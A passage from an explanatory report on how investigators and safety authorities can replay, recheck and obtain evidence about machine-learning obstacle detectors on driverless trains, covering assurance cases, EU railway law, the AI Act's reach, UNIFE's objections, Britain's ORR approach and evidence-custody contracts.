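The project used a method from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) that starts from known weaknesses of trained models. For each weakness, engineers set goals for the particular train, turn them into verifiable requirements, and attach evidence. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025), Zeller and Schnitzer list 22 concerns, including wrong labels, unrepresentative data and lack of robustness. They found suitable methods for many of these, but setting the pass mark often takes expert judgement, because nobody can calculate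 exactly how a weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

The project could not show that it had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real images or with unreliable behaviour in rare situations, and it did not address the model's uncertainty. Methods exist for detecting gradual changes in the data, but the project had not applied them to its train. Zeller and Schnitzer dismissed the concern that what counts as an obstacle might change, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is reasonable for human bodies, but people's clothing and vehicles will change, so the lack of a check for gradual changes is important.

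These gaps are in conditions where investigators would most expect accidents. Fraunhofer IKS reports that German technical inspection bodies assessed the approach conceptually, which is a much weaker test than authorising a train. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) notes that current European railway standards offer no concrete route for trained models in train control, so an assessor has no agreed list of claims to check a case against.

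An assurance case gives investigators a way to connect an accident with the reasons for authorisation. Suppose the case for the imaginary obstacle detector contained this chain:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector recognises people in all light conditions within its scope of use |
| Narrower goal | Lamp glare does not seriously reduce detection |
| Verifiable requirement | The detector misses at most 1% of people in scenes with lamp glare |
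| Evidence | It missed six people in 1,000 test scenes |

In the earlier example, the detector missed people in 40 of 200 recorded scenes with glare. This 20% miss rate contradicts the 1% requirement, whereas a single miss would not. Every claim that depends on the detector meeting that requirement is now unsupported. Investigators can then ask why the evidence had suggested that the detector met it. Perhaps engineers had added artificial glare to daytime pictures, in which case the same weakness may affect their evidence for fog and snow.

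Sometimes no claim in the safety case will match the event. If the case never mentioned glare, for example, the original analysis overlooked a hazard, and correcting only the model would leave the safety argument incomplete. A claim can also be too broad, because an overall miss rate can meet its target even when the rate at dusk is much higher, as in the earlier timetable example.

Rechecking a claim requires the original test data, the model version and the scoring software. safe.trAIn built a platform for this called SafAIre. According to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, the platform evaluates models on standardised data, simulates faults and produces tamper-proof reports. An investigator could use such a platform to recheck an old result and then test the model on scenes from the accident.

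### Comparing the designs

The answers on replay below assume that the train recorded the necessary inputs and that its software runs in a fixed order.

| Design | Can the event be replayed? | Can investigators locate the faulty stage? | Can they explain the output? | Can they recheck the safety claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checker | Yes, with both cameras' images and the proposed path | They can separate the network's errors from the checker's | Yes for the checker, no for the network | Yes for the code, but the link between rails and a clear track needs tests with obstacles |
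| Separate stages | Yes, one stage at a time | Yes, if the results are readable | Only as far as the faulty stage | Yes, for each stage and for the whole |
| Concept or prototype model | Yes, like any frozen model | They can separate a wrong concept or match from the final step | Partly | Yes, with the same tests as for other networks |
| Parallel channels | Yes, with every channel's input | Yes, if the channels disagreed | Only by comparison between channels | Only with a measured rate of shared misses |
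| Scope-of-use monitor | Yes, with the monitor's own inputs | They can separate use outside the scope from an error within it | No, though an alarm may suggest a condition to test | Only with measured rates of missed and false alarms |
| Formal proof | It makes no difference | It rules out faults in the proved part if the assumptions hold | Only for the proved property | Yes, by checking the proof and its assumptions |
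| Assurance case | No, but it can require the recordings | It identifies a false or missing claim instead | No | Yes, if the test data and model versions survive |

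## What safety authorities and investigators can demand

Investigators can recheck a safety case only if the test data and model versions have been kept, they can obtain them, and someone on their side knows how to run the model. European railway law provides much more for access than for record-keeping or skill. If an obstacle detector misses a person and the manufacturer refuses to hand over the model, investigators need a legal right to it. That right doesn't help if the manufacturer has already deleted that version; the law would have had to require the manufacturer to keep it.

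### Powers under existing railway law

Directive (EU) 2016/798, the European railway safety directive, requires an independent investigation after every serious accident. Investigation bodies may also examine incidents that could have led to a serious accident. If the detector misses a person who jumps clear, BEA-TT may investigate but does not have to. It has up to two months to decide, but by then a recorder that keeps images for a few hours will have overwritten them unless the operator saved a copy.

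The directive gives investigators access to the site, the trains, the onboard recorders and other relevant evidence. It specifically lists the records of train companies, infrastructure managers, maintenance entities and the safety authority, but not those of manufacturers, who usually hold the training data. The general wording about relevant evidence probably covers their records too, but a manufacturer could dispute this, and a subcontractor outside Europe may be hard to compel.

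Safety authorities supervise how operators manage risk. They can inspect premises and documents, including those of manufacturers where necessary, and can restrict or suspend operations at once if they find a serious risk. EPSF may therefore have a clearer claim to a manufacturer's files than BEA-TT. But a safety authority may have helped to authorise the train, so the investigation body needs to see the same files for itself.

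Regulation 402/2013 provides a third route. Under it, an independent assessor examines the evidence for any significant change before service begins. After an accident, that assessor will know the evidence better than almost anyone outside the manufacturer. But the assessor also judged the evidence sufficient, and so should not be the investigators' only expert.

| Evidence | Usual holder | Right to obtain it | Duty to have kept it |
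|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images and detector outputs | Operator | Clear, if they exist | No specific duty |
| Model parameters and code | Manufacturer | Probable | Only as far as the authorisation files include them |
| Training images and labels | Manufacturer or its subcontractor | Probable, but harder to enforce | No specific duty |
| A working replay computer | Nobody, unless a contract requires one | None, if nobody built one | No specific duty |

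Keeping the files would cost little because they would fit on one ordinary disk. At the sizes used earlier, a model takes up about 200 megabytes and 100,000 uncompressed training images take up about 620 gigabytes.

### Reporting across borders

The same frozen model may run in several countries, each with its own safety authority. For example, five countries might each record 4,000 encounters with the detector whose accepted rate is one miss in 10,000. One country records two misses and the other four record one each. If the detector met its accepted rate, a single country would still see at least one miss 33% of the time and at least two 6% of the time, so no authority has strong evidence of a problem on its own. The combined total of six misses in 20,000 encounters is, as shown earlier, strong evidence that the detector does not meet that rate.

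A planned European system could make this kind of pooling routine. The common safety method for assessing safety level and performance (CSM ASLP) would set rules for reporting events to a shared database, the Information Sharing System. The method was still a draft in December 2025, when eleven rail associations sent the European Commission their *Sector stakeholder view on the forthcoming adoption of the CSM ASLP* (2025).

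The associations supported learning from events at the European level but objected to the draft's reporting scope, deadlines and data structures. They asked for a new impact assessment and wanted the duties to begin only once the database was fully tested. They also asked for a "report once, use many" system, so that companies would not have to enter the same event in both national and European databases.

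Two requests in their letter are relevant to learned components, although the letter does not discuss such components. Clear priorities for safety alerts would help an urgent warning about a shared model stand out from routine reports. Protection from liability for people and organisations that supply information could encourage a manufacturer to report a weakness early. However, the database would help find shared weaknesses only if each report identified the model version. Otherwise, analysts could not tell whether six failures to detect a person, spread across five countries, involved one detector or several.

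### How the AI Act reaches railways

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15 include automatic logging (Article 12) and enough transparency for users to interpret the output (Article 13).

An obstacle detector on a main-line train would count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which covers safety components of products that need third-party assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. One of those laws is Directive (EU) 2016/797 on railway interoperability. But the directive is in Section B of the annex, and Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this exemption. The only provisions that apply in full to these products are Article 6(1), a new article on real-world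 testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws.

The logging and transparency duties therefore do not bind train manufacturers directly. They can apply to railways only through future railway rules, under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 106*. That provision requires the Commission to take the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 "into account" when it adopts acts on interoperability specifications that concern AI safety components. It has applied since 27 July 2026, but it binds the Commission rather than manufacturers and sets no deadline. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, sector laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

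Other products have firmer arrangements:

| Product | How the requirements reach it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cableway | Directly from the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through additions to the machinery regulation, which the Commission must adopt | 2 August 2028 |
| Main-line train | Through future interoperability specifications | None |

Ireland's rail regulator, the Commission for Railway Regulation, has to work with two of these arrangements. It already oversees AI in cableways under the Act and is preparing for possible further responsibilities in rail.

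For machinery, the European Union also told the Commission to reflect the Act's rules on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 106 omits these rules, although they are among the most useful after an accident. The Act also does not give railway authorities the access to training data and source code that it gives to the authorities that supervise products it regulates directly.

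Copying the EU AI Act's logging requirement into railway law would not guarantee that investigators could replay a component's behaviour. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically, but a log of times, labels and scores might satisfy it without any camera images. The Act's general minimum for keeping logs is six months, whereas RAIB's investigation at Shap took about 13 months.

Trials are a partial exception, because the new Article 60a lets countries allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to check them against Articles 8 to 15. The company and the national authority must agree a test plan, and the company must report serious incidents during the trial. An authority could use the plan to require full recordings and a demonstration replay before any application for authorisation.

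The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that looks for cracked rails should still count as a safety component if inspectors rely on it to find dangerous cracks, even if the manufacturer presents it as a maintenance aid, because a missed crack could derail a train.

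### The argument over new duties

UNIFE (2025), the association of European rail suppliers, argues that general digital laws suit consumer goods better than trains. A new train can take seven years to get from contract to authorisation. Production then lasts seven to ten years, and the trains run for more than 30. If new rules arrive partway through, suppliers may have to redesign equipment they have already priced and tested, and trains in the same fleet may fall under different rules. UNIFE also argues that railway law already requires rigorous assessment of AI on trains in service, so a second set of tests would add cost and delay.

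It therefore asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act and an exemption for AI in rail products already certified under existing safety law. It also wanted urban railways treated the same as main lines. Metros and trams fall outside the interoperability specifications, so the arrangement in Article 2(2) does not cover them.

The concern about duplication is reasonable, since two authorities could otherwise examine the same detector using different definitions of accuracy. But the case for a pause is weaker for main-line trains, because the Act's technical duties never applied to them directly.

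The long life of trains is also a reason to settle some duties early. Suppose an operator signs a contract in 2027, the train is authorised in 2034 and production ends in 2044. The last trains could still be running in 2074. If the law exempts existing contracts from a recording duty, investigators could lack evidence for almost half a century. Adding equipment later is difficult, as Network Rail found when it considered a separate data logger for the Cambrian line.

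UNIFE wants the Commission to order harmonised standards for AI in rail, written with ERA and aligned with existing safety assessments, so it does not oppose all specific rules. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the duties should come from and when they should start. A short railway rule could require operators and manufacturers to keep the input, outputs and exact state for a fixed period, and to demonstrate a replay before authorisation. This would avoid most of the duplication that worries UNIFE, and manufacturers would know the requirement before they designed the train.

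### Britain's approach

Britain has chosen to apply its existing law. ORR's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (May 2026) describes the regulator's role as ensuring that AI in regulated activities remains "transparent, governable, auditable" and consistent with legal duties, without regulating AI itself. Operators must manage digital risks through the same safety management systems they use for any other risk.

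This approach is flexible and covers learned components without having to define AI. But "auditable" is not yet a test that an operator can pass or fail. A detector that logs only its final label is auditable in a weak sense, because someone can read the log. Under EPSF's stricter R3 and R4, investigators must be able to reproduce the output and examine it critically.

Two planned documents could make ORR's expectations clearer. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised a Digital Safety Strategy, with a supporting chapter on digital risks, by the end of September, but it does not appear to have published the strategy by early December. Updated guidance on how British safety law and the common risk assessment method apply to AI is due by the end of December.

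The action plan only outlines how the strategy will deal with manufacturers. ORR wants them to cooperate more with duty holders, the companies legally responsible for safety, such as train operators and Network Rail. The plan does not specify whether cooperation includes handing over a model, keeping old versions or helping with a replay.

British railway companies already have a duty to cooperate on safety. According to RSSB, this duty has worked well where systems meet at a clear boundary, such as between train and track, but less well for openly sharing data and knowledge across the industry. Investigating a learned component depends on such sharing. An operator can tell a manufacturer that a detector missed someone, but to find out why, the operator may need thousands of training images that it did not know existed.

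Operators also need access to the model for their own investigations. ORR expects them to investigate signalling "wrong-side failures" (failures that leave the railway less safe) thoroughly enough to find the root causes. It regards the quality of those investigations as critical to preventing rare, severe accidents. If a detector failed in an equivalent way, an operator without access to the model could report the event but not properly investigate it.

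### The state of standards

Standards could turn broad duties into specific tests. For its strategy, ORR's *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) named EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716, which cover railway safety and software, and IEC 62443 and IEC 63452, which cover cybersecurity. None is a standard for machine learning. A working group was still drafting IEC 63452 in September 2026, according to Sherwood-Hale's interview *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (2026).

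General European standards for high-risk AI are late as well, which is one reason the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies meet both the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I. Since the annex includes railway interoperability, this could lead to the kind of standard that UNIFE wants. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but the Omnibus sets no date for the standards.

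An authority can agree specific tests with each applicant without waiting for a consensus on how to prove that a neural network is safe. To test reproducibility, it could choose ten past journeys at random and ask the applicant to replay them within a week. This would reveal a missing library or calibration file while the engineers who know the system are still available.

### Trade secrets and contracts

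A manufacturer has good reason to protect its model, because a competitor with the parameters could copy years of work. UNIFE raises similar concerns about the Data Act, the European law on access to data from connected products. It wants simpler exemptions for trade secrets and a way for suppliers to recover the cost of producing data. It also wants the duty to share data with third parties to cover only those in the EU.

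Investigators rarely need to publish the information a manufacturer most wants to protect. For example, they can report that glare and a dark coat caused a missed detection without releasing any of the model's parameters. Secrecy becomes a safety problem if it prevents investigators from testing the model or warning other operators about the conditions in which it fails.

The purchase contract is the best place to settle access, because the operator still has bargaining power before it signs. Article 25(4) of the AI Act is a useful model, although it does not apply directly to main-line trains. The regulation think tank CERRE explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that companies supplying components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give the system's provider. CERRE notes that the Act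 does not specify what this should include. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt, so a manufacturer that builds its detector on a free pretrained network may have nobody to ask about the original training data.

A railway contract could cover these points:

- The manufacturer keeps every version that enters service, with its training data, code and test results, until the last train carrying it retires.
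- An independent custodian holds a sealed copy and a working replay computer, and releases them after an accident or if the manufacturer closes.
- The manufacturer gives the safety authority a cryptographic hash of each version when it enters service.
- The same duties bind subcontractors.

The hash lets investigators check that the version they receive is the one that was on the train, without revealing anything useful about the model. The custodian protects against the loss of records, since a train may run for longer than its supplier exists. Few of the Cambrian system's original design records had survived by the time investigators needed them.

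### Who can interpret the evidence

Safety authorities employ few people with the necessary skills. EPSF acknowledged in 2023 that it had no expertise in machine learning. In Britain, ORR had a dedicated digital safety inspector and was training others, according to *Working with the rail industry to respond to cyber security threats* (Appleton, 2024). ORR had also developed an inspection tool with 63 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, suppliers and staff competence. The answers can show whether an operator controls its software versions, but the operator can give them without replaying a neural network.

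ORR has also bought outside help. It tendered a contract worth up to £25,000 for a review of recent incidents and threats, a proposed digital safety strategy and the accompanying risk chapter, all within about ten weeks. At £1,000 a day, £25,000 would pay for 25 days of work. That can support a policy document, but a full investigation with controlled replays could easily use up the same budget before reaching a conclusion.

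A permanent specialist team in each country would know the local railway and could start work at once, but it would be hard to keep in practice. If 20 countries each had a team of four and one major case every two years, 80 specialists would handle ten cases a year. A shared laboratory with 12 specialists could handle the same ten cases, and its staff would learn from all of them. It could also afford to keep spare computers for many types of train.

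A shared laboratory would be slower to reach an accident site, and it could face a conflict of interest if it had tested the same detector for authorisation. In that case, different staff should do the accident work, and the investigation body should choose the tests. National bodies would still need a few people who could secure the evidence, decide what to ask and recognise a weak answer.

Contracted experts can fill gaps in knowledge, such as how a rare processor works. But the people who know a detector best have often worked for its manufacturer or hope to do so. ORR's tender required bidders to declare conflicts of interest and propose safeguards, and ORR could reject bids whose safeguards were inadequate. An investigation body could agree similar terms with several experts in advance, so that it would not have to start procurement while a fleet stood idle.

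Without any of these arrangements, the supplier may be the only party interpreting its own failure. Suppliers have to take part in investigations, as Hitachi and Uber did in the Cambrian and Tempe cases. But even an honest supplier's engineers may test only the explanations they find plausible, or stop at one that requires a cheap correction.

Besides running their own tests on the model, investigators can check whether the supplier's explanation helps predict the detector's other failures. Suppose the supplier blames the accident on a combination of glare and dark clothing. The investigators select 20 other recorded scenes containing a person, including ten in which the detector missed the person. They give the images and the written explanation to an analyst who has no access to the model or its outputs, and ask which ten people the detector missed. Someone choosing at random would identify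 eight or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. If the analyst does no better than chance, the explanation is wrong, too vague, or applicable only to the original accident, and the investigators should not use it to decide which other trains are safe to run.
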